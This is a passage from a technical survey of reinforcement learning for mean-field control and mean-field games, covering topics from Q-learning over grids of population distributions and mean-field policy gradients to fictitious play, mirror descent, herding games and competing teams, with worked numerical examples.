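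Exchangeable agents can act optimally with much less information. Suppose that the optimal policy is uᵢ = −axᵢ − bs, where s is the sum of all states. If agent 1 observes s, every other agent can recover −bs as u₁ + ax₁. Each of them can therefore use the optimal policy after seeing only its own state and the state and action of agent 1, without observing the mean field.

The extra freedom creates a new difficulty for learning. In the two-agent example, the policy can respond strongly to x₁ even with k₁ close to zero, if ℓ is very large. The cost therefore need not go to infinity as the policy's parameters grow, and descent can keep increasing them without converging.

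Liu and colleagues construct a case in which the ideal policy has k₁ = 0 and a response to x₁ of 0.288. No finite ℓ can produce that response, because ℓ × 0 = 0. During descent, the cost approached its lower limit of 0.2404 while ℓ grew without bound. Stopping early gave k₁ = 0.0122, ℓ = 22.8 and a cost of 0.2416. This was still 37% below 0.3813, the lowest cost without the action link.

Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖M‖² to the cost discourages very large action gains, and gradient descent in continuous time then always converges to a stationary point. With λ = 0.001, the lowest penalised cost in the example is 0.2745. A smaller λ brings the optimum closer to that of the original problem, but it slowed convergence in the simulations.

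If the observation condition holds and the centralised optimum is not one of the rare exceptions, descent converges exponentially fast to an optimal policy from any start close enough to it, even without the penalty. Global convergence is still not guaranteed, because the set of feasible policies can be disconnected and a stationary point of the penalised cost can be a poor policy.

In a simulation with six agents, the centralised optimum had a cost of 92.0. When the penalty was so high that agents effectively ignored each other's actions, descent ended at 130.1, 41% higher. The gap shrank as the researchers added action links. With 14 of the 15 possible links, the condition held and descent reached the optimum, but most of the improvement had come from the first 12.

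### What each remedy requires

| Condition | Guarantee | What agents must share |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic invariance, over a finite horizon | Descent finds the best linear policy with memory | Whatever others used to choose actions that affect an agent's observations |
| Players with equal weight who interact through averages | Stated convergence to equilibrium, with a gap in the proof and support from a simple case and simulations | The population average and the learner's gains |
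| Strong damping, with each agent acting on its own states | No bad minima in the damped problem | Nothing while acting |
| Influence that fades with distance | Excess cost of the shortened optimal gain shrinks exponentially, or almost so, with range | The states of agents within that range |
| History policies of the form KS_p, with estimates that vary in every direction | Descent converges to the optimum, up to an error that shrinks with the length of the history | All recent observations and actions, in one controller |
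| Enough observed states and actions, and an optimum that is not a rare exception | Descent converges to the centralised optimum from nearby starts | At least as many state and action variables per agent as the system has state variables |

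## Learning algorithms for cooperative populations

Outside the linear-quadratic model, a matrix of gains generally cannot describe the best common policy. A central learner can then work on the lifted problem, whose state is the population distribution, or adjust the parameters of a common policy directly. The first approach can guarantee a policy close to the global optimum, but its tables quickly become too large.

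### Q-learning on a grid of distributions

In the lifted problem, the planner observes the distribution μ and chooses a decision rule h, where h(u | x) is the probability that an agent in state x takes action u. Both vary continuously, so Carmona and Laurière round them to finite grids and run Q-learning on the result:

1. Choose a grid of distributions and a grid of decision rules, and set every entry Q(μ, h) to zero.
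2. At the current distribution μ, choose a rule h, usually the one with the lowest entry and sometimes a random one.
3. Apply h to the whole population in a simulator, which returns the average cost c(μ, h) and the next distribution.
4. Round the next distribution to the nearest grid point, μ′.
5. Update the entry for μ and h, then continue from μ′:

Q(μ, h) ← (1 − α) Q(μ, h) + α [ c(μ, h) + γ min over h′ of Q(μ′, h′) ]

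The minimum is taken over rules for the whole population, so learning with this table can find the coin-toss rule in the two-road example. Exploration also differs from the single-agent case, because all agents follow the same randomly chosen rule.

The size of the table does not depend on the number of agents, but it grows exponentially with the number of states. With steps of 0.1, each grid point is a way of dividing ten units among the states. There are 66 ways to do this with three states and 92,378 with ten. There are even more decision rules. With two actions, the first action has 11 possible probabilities in each state, so there are 11^d rules for d states.

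| States | Distributions | Decision rules | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 121 | 1,331 |
| 3 | 66 | 1,331 | 87,846 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 161,051 | 161 million |
| 10 | 92,378 | 26 billion | 2.4 × 10^15 |

When the grid is already fine, halving its step multiplies the number of entries by about 32 for three states and by about 500,000 for ten.

A coarse grid, however, can change the dynamics. In the earlier infection example, an infected share of 10% grows to 12.5% in a day and eventually settles at 60%. With grid steps of 0.1, the learner rounds 12.5% back to 10%, so the share stays at 10% in its model. With steps of 0.01, the share rises to 59%.

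Carmona and Laurière prove that, with high probability, the table comes within ε′ of the true optimal values, where ε′ is an arbitrarily small learning error plus a constant times the grid spacing. More updates reduce only the learning error. The guarantee is global and allows common noise. It assumes that costs, the next distribution and the optimal value all change smoothly with the distribution, and that the learner keeps revisiting every table entry. With a simulator that can start from any distribution, the learner can easily meet the last condition by cycling through the table.

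The theorem's bound on the number of updates grows at least as fast as the table size to the power 4.3. For the three-state example, whose table has 87,846 entries, the bound is more than 10^21, though it is probably very pessimistic. The theorem also assumes that the planner sees the exact distribution of an infinite population. Carmona and Laurière expect that a version based on a finite population is possible but do not prove one.

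### Averaging over nearby grid points

In *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020) replace rounding with kernel regression, which estimates the value at a point from a weighted average of nearby grid points. In the infection example, a share of 12.5% lies between the grid points 10% and 20%. A triangular kernel, whose weights fall linearly with distance, gives these points weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The value estimate therefore reflects the growth in infection, even on the coarse grid.

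Their algorithm first collects data and then computes:

1. Explore until every grid point, meaning every pair of a distribution and a rule, has at least one observation nearby.
2. For each grid point, average the rewards and next distributions from the nearby observations.
3. Update all values repeatedly with the Bellman equation, using the kernel whenever the next distribution falls between grid points.

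One observation per grid point is enough because the model has no common noise, which makes the next distribution deterministic. Ordinary Q-learning has to visit each entry many times to average out the randomness.

Gu and colleagues prove that the estimated values differ from the optimal ones by at most a constant times the grid spacing. For a real team of N agents, there is an additional error of order 1/√N. These are again global guarantees, and the number of samples does not depend on N. But a learner that cannot restart the simulator at will has to steer the population near every grid point. If this can take up to M steps, the bound on the exploration time grows as the number of decision rules raised to the power M + 1. With 1,331 rules and M = 2, this factor is about 2.4 billion.

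The theorem also requires γ(2L_P + 1) < 1, where L_P measures how strongly transition probabilities respond to the distributions of states and actions. At γ = 0.9, L_P must be below about 0.056. The infection example has L_P = 0.5, so the theorem covers it only if γ is below 0.5, so that a cost tomorrow counts less than half as much as one today.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on a network in which 5 to 100 senders share a link of limited capacity. Each sender chooses how fast to transmit, and senders lose packets if the average rate exceeds the capacity per sender. With γ = 0.5 and a grid spacing of 0.1, the values converged within 15 sweeps through the grid. With up to 10 senders, the kernel did about as well as rounding to the nearest grid point, since steps of 0.1 describe ten agents exactly. With 65 or more senders, the average reward was 1.4 with the triangular kernel and 1.07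 with rounding.

A deep reinforcement learning method that does not use the mean field did best with fewer than 35 senders, but its performance fell as the population grew. Above 40 senders, the kernel method was the best of the four algorithms compared.

### Neural networks instead of tables

A neural network can take the distribution as its input, so it needs no grid. For ten states, the input is a list of ten numbers. An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor turns the distribution into a decision rule, and the critic estimates future cost. After each step, the learner adds the cost it just incurred to the critic's estimate for the next distribution and compares the sum with the critic's estimate for the current one. If the sum is lower, the learner makes the rule it just tried more likely. The learner also uses the difference to correct the critic.

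The actor has to try different rules on the whole population, for instance by adding the same random noise to every agent's instructions. The planner's action is then the rule itself, so the usual policy-gradient formula accounts for the rule's effect on the next distribution. But the global convergence guarantees for tabular methods no longer apply, because the network may be unable to represent the best rule and training can stop at a poor one.

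### The missing term in the policy gradient

The usual formula fails if the learner treats one agent as the decision-maker and takes the distribution as given. Suppose a central learner wants to lower the average travel time in the two-road example by adjusting m, the probability that a driver takes the shortcut. An estimator such as REINFORCE uses each driver's choice and travel time but holds the two travel times, 1 and m, fixed. Its estimate of the slope of average travel time with respect to m is therefore m − 1 on average, while the true slope is 2m − 1.

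The estimate is negative whenever m is below 1, so the learner keeps raising m until all drivers are on the shortcut. It reaches the selfish equilibrium even though it controls every driver and its objective is to minimize average delay. The missing term, m, is the delay that an extra driver causes for the others.

Meunier, Pham and Reisinger (2026), in *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control*, derive the full gradient for problems that last several steps. It has three parts:

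- the ordinary policy gradient, with the path of the distribution held fixed
- the effect of the policy on rewards through the distribution
- the effect of the policy on later transitions and actions through the distribution

Without a model of how rewards and transitions depend on the distribution, a learner cannot calculate the last two. Meunier and colleagues estimate them by perturbing the distribution in a simulator. They take the logarithm of each state's share, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation ε, then exponentiate the results and rescale them to sum to 1. For example, with ε = 0.2 and standard normal draws of 1 and −1, an even split becomes about 60:40. A simulated agent then acts and moves as if this were the real distribution.

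Because the learner knows the noise, it can measure how the noise changes rewards. In the two-road example, suppose the learner adds noise ελ, where λ has mean 0 and variance 1, directly to the share m that determines the travel time on the shortcut. The average travel time becomes 1 − m + m(m + ελ). Multiplying this by λ/ε and averaging over many draws of λ gives m, which is the missing term.

In general, the gradient estimate is an average over simulated runs of

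Σ over t of [ (1/ε) λₜ ∇ℓₜ + ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ) ] × (total reward from step t onwards)

where ℓₜ is the list of logarithms of the shares at step t, and ∇ℓₜ describes how this list changes with the policy's parameters. The learner has to estimate ∇ℓₜ as well. It uses the same trick, with "being in state x at step t" as the reward, and works forward in time because each distribution depends only on earlier ones.

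The method requires a simulator that outputs the true distribution and can also expose an agent to a false one. Exposing an agent to a false distribution is impossible in a live population. The method also assumes finitely many states, no common noise and a finite horizon T.

The estimate's bias is of order ε, but the bound on this bias grows exponentially with T if the distribution affects transitions. Reducing ε lowers the bias but increases the random error. In the worst case, the bound on the mean squared error contains a term of order ε^(−2T−4), so for T = 5, halving ε multiplies this term by 16,384. Meunier and colleagues call this a "curse of time". Their theorems show that the estimated gradient is close to the true one, but this does not guarantee a global optimum because, as with distributed information, even exact gradient steps can stop at a poor policy.

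They tested the method on three small problems, using the exact distribution of an infinite population:

- In the problem with two states on which ordinary Q-learning failed earlier, now with a horizon of two steps, the best policy stays in state 1 with probability 0.25. The learned probability was off by 0.005 on average with ε = 0.2 and by 0.054 with ε = 2.
- In the computer-security problem with four states, the population under the learned policy ended up close to the distribution that Q-learning on the lifted problem had found. The learner trained on episodes of only 3 steps, to limit the curse of time, but the policy worked in tests of 50 steps.
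- In the third problem, agents on a ring of ten positions have to spread out to match a target distribution. They can stay or move one position in either direction. Training was more stable with ε = 1 or 2 than with smaller values, though the two settings produced visibly different movements.

The third problem shows the advantage of a neural network over a table. With ten states, three actions and steps of 0.1, a table would need about 10^23 entries. The policy was a small network, although training it took 100,000 episodes.

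### Central training with local execution

During training, these methods use the distribution of the whole population, which the agents may not be able to observe later. Without common noise, the learner can predict the distribution and give the agents one decision rule for each time step, but small prediction errors may grow, as described earlier.

Central training also works if agents receive only a noisy reading y of their own state. The planner then chooses rules h(u | y) that depend on the reading. If O(y | x) is the probability of reading y in state x, the distribution evolves as

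μ′(x′) = Σ over x of μ(x) Σ over y of O(y | x) Σ over u of h(u | y) P(x′ | x, u, μ)

The planner sees μ during training, but it can no longer give different instructions to agents with the same reading. With ten states, two possible readings and two actions, this restriction reduces the number of rules on the grid from 26 billion to 121, although the number of distributions is still 92,378. The search finds the best policy that uses only the current reading, and agents that remember past readings may do better.

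The algorithm of Angiuli and colleagues does not need a population simulator, even for training. A single learning agent estimates the population distribution from its own states while updating an ordinary Q-table. The algorithm is designed to find the control solution if the distribution estimate adapts faster than the table, and the game's equilibrium if it adapts more slowly. The method handles only long-run distributions and deterministic policies, so it cannot represent a randomized solution like the coin toss in the two-road example.

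### Watching k of N agents

The grid methods avoid exponential growth in the number of agents by assuming an infinite population. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) keeps the population finite and trains on a small sample of it. The model has one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and N identical local agents, such as robots. Each local agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on the global agent's state.

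The learner trains a team of k local agents and the global agent, using a simulator that can start from any state. In the full population, the global agent looks at k randomly chosen local agents at every step and acts as if they were the only local agents. Each local agent does the same with itself and k − 1 randomly chosen others.

Anand and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a full team whose agents see everything by at most order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee is global and hardly depends on N, but the constants are large. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. If each agent has ten local states and two actions, the bound on the shortfall in a very large population stays above 10, and so guarantees nothing, until k is about 1,500.

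The computation needed for learning rises quickly with the sample size k. With S local states and A local actions, the table grows like k^(SA) when k is large. With 20 state-action combinations and k = 1,500, it has on the order of 10^63 entries. Anand and colleagues suggest letting k grow like log N, which keeps the computation within a power of log N. But halving the error requires a sample four times as large, so on this schedule the population size N must rise to its fourth power, for example from a million to 10^24.

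In simulations with 8 agents on a six-by-six grid, the total reward rose with k, and small samples performed only slightly worse than the full team. The reward also rose with k in a traffic problem with 8 and 50 agents. The theorem does not cover this second task, because the global agent's state is the average of the local agents' states, while the theorem's model requires the global state to depend only on the global agent's own previous state and action. The model therefore excludes direct congestion, including the two-road example.

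Local agents may also be unable to look at k − 1 others. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, consider the case in which the global agent sees k local agents and each local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the local agents' common policy fixed and train the global agent on a sample of k of them.
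2. Hold the global agent's policy fixed and train the local agents' common policy.

The second step is difficult because the global agent's action depends on other local agents that a given local agent cannot see, so the environment is not Markov from that local agent's point of view. Anand and Karmarkar reformulate the problem as a chain of short episodes to which a standard learning algorithm applies.

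Apart from learning errors, both steps improve the same team reward, so the process cannot cycle. It ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither the global agent nor a local agent can raise the team's reward by more than order 1/√k by changing its policy alone.

Such an equilibrium can be far from the global optimum. Suppose a dispatcher opens one of two warehouses and robots choose which one to go to. If the robots all go to the open warehouse, the team earns 1 at the first warehouse or 2 at the second. It earns nothing if they go to the closed one. If the dispatcher and the robots both start with the first warehouse, switching only one side to the second reduces the reward to 0, so alternating training stays at a reward of 1.

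### Learning with several types of agent

Anand and colleagues handle different types of agent by making the type a fixed part of an agent's state. This worsens their bound on the reward by only a small logarithmic factor. Sampling may miss a rare type. If 9 of 10,000 vehicles are ambulances, a random sample of 100 contains no ambulance about 91% of the time. But each local agent's reward has a weight of 1/N in this model, so a rare type contributes little to the total. The model does not cover the harder case that Mondal and colleagues address, in which each type matters separately.

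Each extra type adds to the exponent in the table size. If every type has two states and two actions and k = 14, which is about log N for a million agents, the table size is of order 14^4, or about 38,000, for one type and 14^12, or about 57 trillion, for three. Anand and colleagues show that when k is of order log N, the running time stays polynomial in N if the number of types grows no faster than log N / log log N. They say the method of Mondal and colleagues can handle only a constant number of types.

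## Learning algorithms for non-cooperative populations

An obvious algorithm follows from the definition of a mean-field equilibrium. It starts with a guess at the population distribution, computes the best response to it, computes the distribution that results if everyone uses this response, and repeats. As Laurière and colleagues show, an agent can find the best response with single-agent methods such as Q-learning, and the evolution equation gives the new distribution. The distribution may never stop changing, but if it does, the policy is an equilibrium.

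### Best responses that never settle

Suppose a large population chooses between two beaches, and the second is half the size of the first. If a share m of the population goes to the first beach, the reward is −m there and −2(1 − m) at the second. The only equilibrium is m = 2/3, where the rewards are equal.

If the first guess is m = 0.66, the first beach is slightly better, so everyone's best response is to go there. That makes m = 1, so everyone's best response is now to go to the second beach. The share m then alternates between 0 and 1, however close the first guess was to 2/3.

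The jumps occur because a tiny change in rewards can switch the best response from one action to another. A softmax response is smoother. Agents who use it choose the first beach with probability

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp((3m − 2)/τ))

where 3m − 2 is the reward at the second beach minus the reward at the first. The temperature τ sets how much agents randomise. This is the best response for agents who also receive a bonus of τ times the entropy of their policy, so the method is called entropy regularisation.

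The slope of m′ as a function of m is never steeper than 3/(4τ). If τ is above 0.75, this bound is below 1, so each round shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed proportion. The map is then a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same point from any starting guess. At τ = 1, the distance to that point falls by at least a quarter per round.

| Temperature | Behaviour of the loop | Regularised equilibrium | Exploitability with the original rewards |
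|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jumps between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Settles into jumps between 0.15 and 0.96 | 0.599 | 0.08 |
| 1 | Converges | 0.571 | 0.12 |
| 10 | Converges | 0.512 | 0.23 |

The contraction argument no longer applies below a temperature of τ = 0.75, although the loop still converges from nearby guesses down to about 0.73. Higher temperatures make the loop more stable but move its end point away from the true equilibrium. At τ = 10, agents choose between the two actions almost uniformly at random, which has an exploitability of 0.25.

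Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games*, consider this a general weakness of methods that rely on contraction. The contraction condition usually holds only with so much regularisation that the policy is close to uniform and reveals little about the original game. The problem is worse in games with many steps, because the effect of a small policy change on the population can grow.

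Where contraction does hold, the loop is easy to extend. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) adapts it to simulators that may be wrong. In each round, agents compute the best policy for the worst transition probabilities in a plausible set. Wang proves that this version converges under an additional assumption.

### Averaging past responses

Another remedy is to move only part of the way towards the best response. In round k of fictitious play, the population moves by a fraction 1/k, so its distribution is the average of all the responses so far. If everyone starts at the first beach and ties go to that beach, the average share there is 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.67 in the first six rounds. After k rounds, this share is within 1/k of 2/3. The individual responses still jump between 0 and 1, so the learner has to keep the average policy rather than the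 latest one.

The average converges here because crowding lowers the reward. The general condition is monotonicity. For rewards r(x, μ) that depend on the agent's state and the distribution, it requires

Σ over x of [r(x, μ) − r(x, μ′)] [μ(x) − μ′(x)] ≤ 0

for any two distributions μ and μ′. States that become more crowded must, on balance, become less rewarding. For the two beaches, the sum is −3(m − m′)².

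A short calculation shows how monotonicity helps. Let b be the best response to μ in a game with one move, and write r(μ) for the list of rewards. The exploitability of μ is then E = r(μ)·(b − μ). In a continuous-time version of fictitious play, μ changes at the rate μ̇ = (b − μ)/t, and E changes at the rate

t × (μ̇ · rate of change of r) − E/t

Jumps in b do not matter, because the old and new responses are equally good when the jump occurs. Monotonicity makes the first term zero or negative. The second term alone would make E shrink like 1/t, so E shrinks at least that fast. The argument also covers games with several steps if the population affects rewards but not transitions.

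In such games the learner has to average occupation measures, which give the share of all agents that are in a given state and take a given action. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, describe how to convert an occupation measure into a policy by dividing the share taking an action in a state by the share in that state. Suppose that under one policy 10% of agents reach a junction and turn left, while under another 30% reach it and turn right. Under the averaged policy, agents at the junction turn left with probability 1/4.

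They also give an identity for calculating exploitability state by state. With the population's path fixed, an action's shortfall is the reward an agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Exploitability is the sum of these shortfalls, each multiplied by the share of agents that incur it. At the softmax solution with τ = 1, for example, 42.9% of agents are at the second beach and each loses 0.287 there, which gives the 0.12 in the table.

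### Adding up rewards

Online mirror descent keeps a score for each action. In each round, it multiplies the action's current value by a step size η and adds the result to the score. The policy is the softmax of the scores. In the two-beach example, with η = 1 and an even initial split, the share at the first beach rises from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.665 over four rounds.

Unlike the softmax loop, mirror descent has no bias in this example. Because the scores accumulate, their difference stops changing only when both beaches have the same reward, at m = 2/3. However, the equilibrium becomes unstable if the step size η is above 3.

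In games with several steps, mirror descent adds up Q-values. The learner only needs to evaluate its current policy against the current population, which is easier than computing a best response, and it doesn't need to store an average of all past policies.

Contraction limits how strongly agents react to each other, whether they avoid crowds or seek them, while monotonicity allows strong reactions but requires crowding to be unpleasant on balance. Multiplying both rewards in the beach example by 100 preserves monotonicity and leaves the equilibrium at 2/3, but the contraction argument then requires a temperature above 75.

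Strict monotonicity, in which the sum is zero only when the two distributions are equal, rules out multiple equilibria. If μ and μ′ were both equilibria, neither population could gain by switching to the other's distribution. Adding the two inequalities that express this makes the sum in the definition at least zero, so μ and μ′ must be equal.

When the sum can be zero for different distributions, simple updates may circle the equilibrium. In a large population playing rock-paper-scissors, for example, the sum is always zero, and mirror descent with a fixed step size spirals outwards. In the simplest case of this kind, the update is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so a step one tenth as long as the distance to the equilibrium increases that distance by about 0.5%.

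A trial step can correct this. The learner takes an ordinary step, calculates the update at the point it reaches, and then applies that update from the original point. In the right-angle case, the distance now shrinks by about 0.5% per round. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) uses this idea for continuous-time games and analyses its convergence under monotonicity. The candidate distributions need not obey the population's evolution equation during the search, so the costs must also be monotone for distributions that violate it.

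In *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026) instead use anchoring, which pulls each step slightly back towards a fixed reference point. They assume that the rewards are monotone and Lipschitz, and that the population does not affect transitions. The possible occupation measures then form a convex polytope, and each round solves a convex quadratic problem over it in polynomial time.

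After T rounds, the error is of order 1/√T. This rate applies to the latest iterate rather than an average, and it requires neither regularisation nor a unique equilibrium. Aydın and colleagues also construct a game in which their algorithm converges no faster. The algorithm assumes a known model, so the rate does not measure how much data a learner needs.

### Little data can still mean a lot of computation

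When the model is unknown, theorists count the samples needed to reach an error of ε. The table summarises the rates compiled by Zeng and colleagues and omits logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | What the method finds | Samples needed | Increase when the error is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | A regularised equilibrium | Order ε⁻² to ε⁻⁵ | 4 to 32 times |
| Strict monotonicity | An equilibrium of the original game | Order ε⁻⁴ | 16 times |
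| Full herding, described below | An equilibrium of the original game | Order ε⁻⁴ | 16 times |

The first row is less favourable than it looks. If contraction held at every temperature, the methods could approach the original equilibrium by lowering the temperature, but Zeng and colleagues calculate that this would double the exponents. In practice, contraction fails before the temperature is low enough to get close to that equilibrium.

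Fitting a model can reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose the rewards at the two beaches are −am and −b(1 − m), with a and b unknown. The learner can find a and b from a few visits and then compute the equilibrium, m = b/(a + b), without observing the population at every possible split.

Jiawei Huang, Niao He and Andreas Krause generalised this idea in 2024. They assume that the true model belongs to a known class and that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the population distribution. Then learning an equilibrium takes only about as many samples as solving a logarithmic number of single-agent problems.

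Computing the equilibrium can still be intractable. Yardim and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for general mean-field games, even when rewards and transitions are Lipschitz. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A typical example is following a path through an exponentially large network from one end to the other. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems, and computer scientists widely believe none exists.

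These results are compatible because they concern different resources, samples and computation time. A learner that already knows the game needs no samples, but it still has to compute the equilibrium. The algorithm of Huang, He and Krause uses data to eliminate wrong models, and their theorem covers the number of samples this takes, but not the time needed to compute equilibria of the remaining models.

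Laurière and colleagues describe a method that converges to an equilibrium in every finite mean-field game. It keeps a growing list of policies, finds the best mixture of them, and adds a best response to that mixture. The difficulty remains, however, because convergence alone does not limit the running time. Aydın and colleagues can prove a polynomial-time result because they consider only monotone games, which are a special case.

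### Linear-quadratic games

Linear-quadratic games replace the general distribution with an average, which makes the best-response loop easier to analyse. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Discrete-Time Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (uz Zaman, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which each agent controls its own linear system and is penalised for its control effort and its distance from the population average. The agent's best response depends on the future path of the average, but standard learning algorithms cannot use future values.

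Under a contraction condition, the equilibrium average follows a linear rule, x̄′ = Fx̄. For a given F, the agent can treat its own state and the average as one larger state and solve an ordinary regulator problem. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold F fixed and learn the agent's gain with an actor-critic method.
2. Replace F by the matrix that describes the average when everyone uses this gain.

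The actor-critic method uses data from one continuing run, which need not have reached its long-run distribution. The paper proves convergence with finitely many samples and bounds how much an agent in a finite population could gain by deviating.

The contraction condition requires a certain constant to be below 1. For agents whose states halve at every step without control, and with a weight of 1 on control effort, the constant is 0.88 if the distance from the average has a weight of 0.25, but 1.03 if that weight is also 1. In both cases there is an equilibrium in which the average halves at every step, because an agent that already matches the average has no reason to act. With exact best responses, the loop reaches this equilibrium from F = 0 even in the second case, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

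*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Control/Game* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) proves that policy gradient converges linearly in a similar continuous-time game with a known model. With the average state and action fixed, the best policy has the form u = −Kx + b, where only b depends on the averages. The agents can therefore learn K by ordinary gradient descent on a cost that satisfies gradient dominance, and then update b and the averages. The result requires conditions that make the equilibrium unique.

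Policy gradient can fail when a few players with different costs control the same system. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) let every player observe the whole state and descend its own cost simultaneously with the others. When all the gradients are zero, each player is at a stationary point of its own regulator problem, so gradient dominance implies that its gain is a best response. Every stationary point of the game is therefore a Nash equilibrium, provided the state varies in every direction.

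Yet the players may move away from this equilibrium, because their combined update is generally not the gradient of any single function. In one example with two players and four parameters, the matrix describing the updates near the equilibrium has eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. Gradient descent reduces errors in directions with positive eigenvalues and increases them in directions with negative ones. With the step size of 0.05 used in the simulation, an error in the direction with eigenvalue −0.21 doubles about every 66 steps.

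Mazumdar and colleagues prove that players who start at random near such an equilibrium almost surely do not converge to it. In two simulated games, the players' gains settled into cycles, and even their time averages did not approach the equilibrium. Smaller steps do not help, because the gradients themselves produce the cycles.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 1,000 random two-player games for each of many parameter settings. The share of games with an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids varied by setting from 0% to about 25%, and they found no such games for one range of parameters.

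These failures are consistent with the convergence results for mean-field games. In the two-player game, each player's gain changes the dynamics the other faces. In the mean-field limit, a single agent has no such effect, and the theorems also require the feedback through the average to be weak or stable. The random games provide little evidence about how often learning would fail with thousands of similar agents. In the simulated deep structured games described earlier, where one player learns and the others copy it, learning converged with ten players.

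### When agents follow the crowd

In many games crowding raises rewards, so monotonicity fails. In the example of the two messaging apps, each person's reward is the share of people on the same app. The softmax loop is a contraction here if τ is above 0.5, but it then always converges to the inefficient even split.

Zeng and colleagues show that some games of this kind are nevertheless easy to learn. Let J(π′; μ^π) be the average reward of an agent that uses π′ while everyone else uses π, and let W(π) = J(π; μ^π) be the reward when all use π. A game is fully herding if there is a constant ρ > 0 such that, for all policies π and π′,

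W(π) − W(π′) ≤ ρ [ J(π; μ^π) − J(π′; μ^π) ]

Suppose that one agent could gain g by switching from π to π′. The right-hand side is then −ρg, so everyone's reward rises by at least ρg if all agents make the same switch. A switch that benefits one agent therefore also raises the common reward, so the best common policy is always an equilibrium, unlike in the two-road example.

The messaging apps satisfy the condition with ρ = 2, because the inequality reduces to the squared distance between two distributions being nonnegative. The same calculation works if the second app is twice as good, with rewards of m and 2(1 − m). Everyone using the first app is still an equilibrium, but each user gets a reward of 1 instead of the 2 they would get if everyone used the second. An algorithm guaranteed to reach an equilibrium could therefore still get stuck on the worse app.

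The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues learns from one continuing run, updating the policy, an estimate of the distribution and an estimate of future rewards after each step. It smooths the updates to keep errors in one from disturbing the others. The simulator must return rewards and transitions for the estimated distribution. After k steps, the error in a fully herding game is of order k^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For other Lipschitz games, the theorem includes an additional error term that does not vanish and depends on how far the game is from full herding.

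The proof that the learned policy is an equilibrium has a gap. After showing that the gradient becomes small, the proof assumes that the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how the parameters affect the action probabilities, is never close to singular. For the softmax policies in the paper, this matrix is always singular because adding the same number to all scores in a state leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Fixing one score per state removes this singularity, but the matrix still approaches a singular one as the probability of one action approaches 1, as happens when everyone joins the same app. The result that the gradient becomes small does not depend on this assumption.

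### Competing teams

In a mean-field type game, each coalition has to learn while the others keep changing their policies. Shao and colleagues developed two learning algorithms for this case.

The first algorithm extends Q-learning on a grid of distributions. Each table entry now depends on the distributions and decision rules of all coalitions. To update an entry, the learner solves a one-step game between the coalitions and uses the value at its equilibrium. The convergence guarantee requires every game solved during training to have either an outcome that is best for all coalitions or a saddle point, where a coalition benefits if another one deviates. Many competitive games have neither, but in tests the algorithm also seemed to work without this condition.

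For two coalitions with three states and three actions each, steps of 0.1 would require about 3.6 × 10^14 table entries per coalition. The second algorithm, DDPG-MFTG, replaces the tables with an actor and a critic network for each coalition, but it has no convergence proof.

Shao and colleagues measured exploitability by training a new best response for each coalition in turn. If this training falls short of the true best response, the estimate is too low. They reported results for games with infinitely many agents per coalition:

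- With two coalitions on a line of three positions, the grid method came close to equilibrium after about 4,000 episodes, with slight fluctuations afterwards.
- With two coalitions that avoid each other in four connected rooms, the networks received distributions with 200 entries in total. Exploitability was lower than for a version in which each coalition saw only its own distribution.
- With four coalitions in a chain, where each of the first three chases the next one, exploitability fell towards zero faster than for this simpler version, but it kept fluctuating between 0 and 100.

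In every game, the average improvement over the simpler method was at least 30%. The exploitability figures are in units of each game's rewards, so they are not comparable between games.

In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025) study two teams with exactly opposite rewards. Their algorithm, MF-MAPPO, builds on proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. All members of a team share one actor network, which takes the agent's own state and both teams' distributions as input. The team's critic takes only the two distributions, so neither network grows with the number of agents.

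In a large population, a team loses little performance when all its members use the same policy. Jeloka and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that bounds this loss at order 1/√N relative to the best combination of individual policies, where N is the size of the smaller team. The bound applies to the optimal common policy, which training may not find.

They first tested the algorithm with 1,000 agents per team on a version of rock-paper-scissors. Agents can keep their current choice or move from rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock. The Blue team starts with everyone on rock and the Red team with everyone on paper. Red does best by first keeping two thirds of its agents on paper and moving one third to scissors, so Blue loses 1/3 on average whatever it does. Both teams can then spread evenly over the three choices, and all later rewards are zero.

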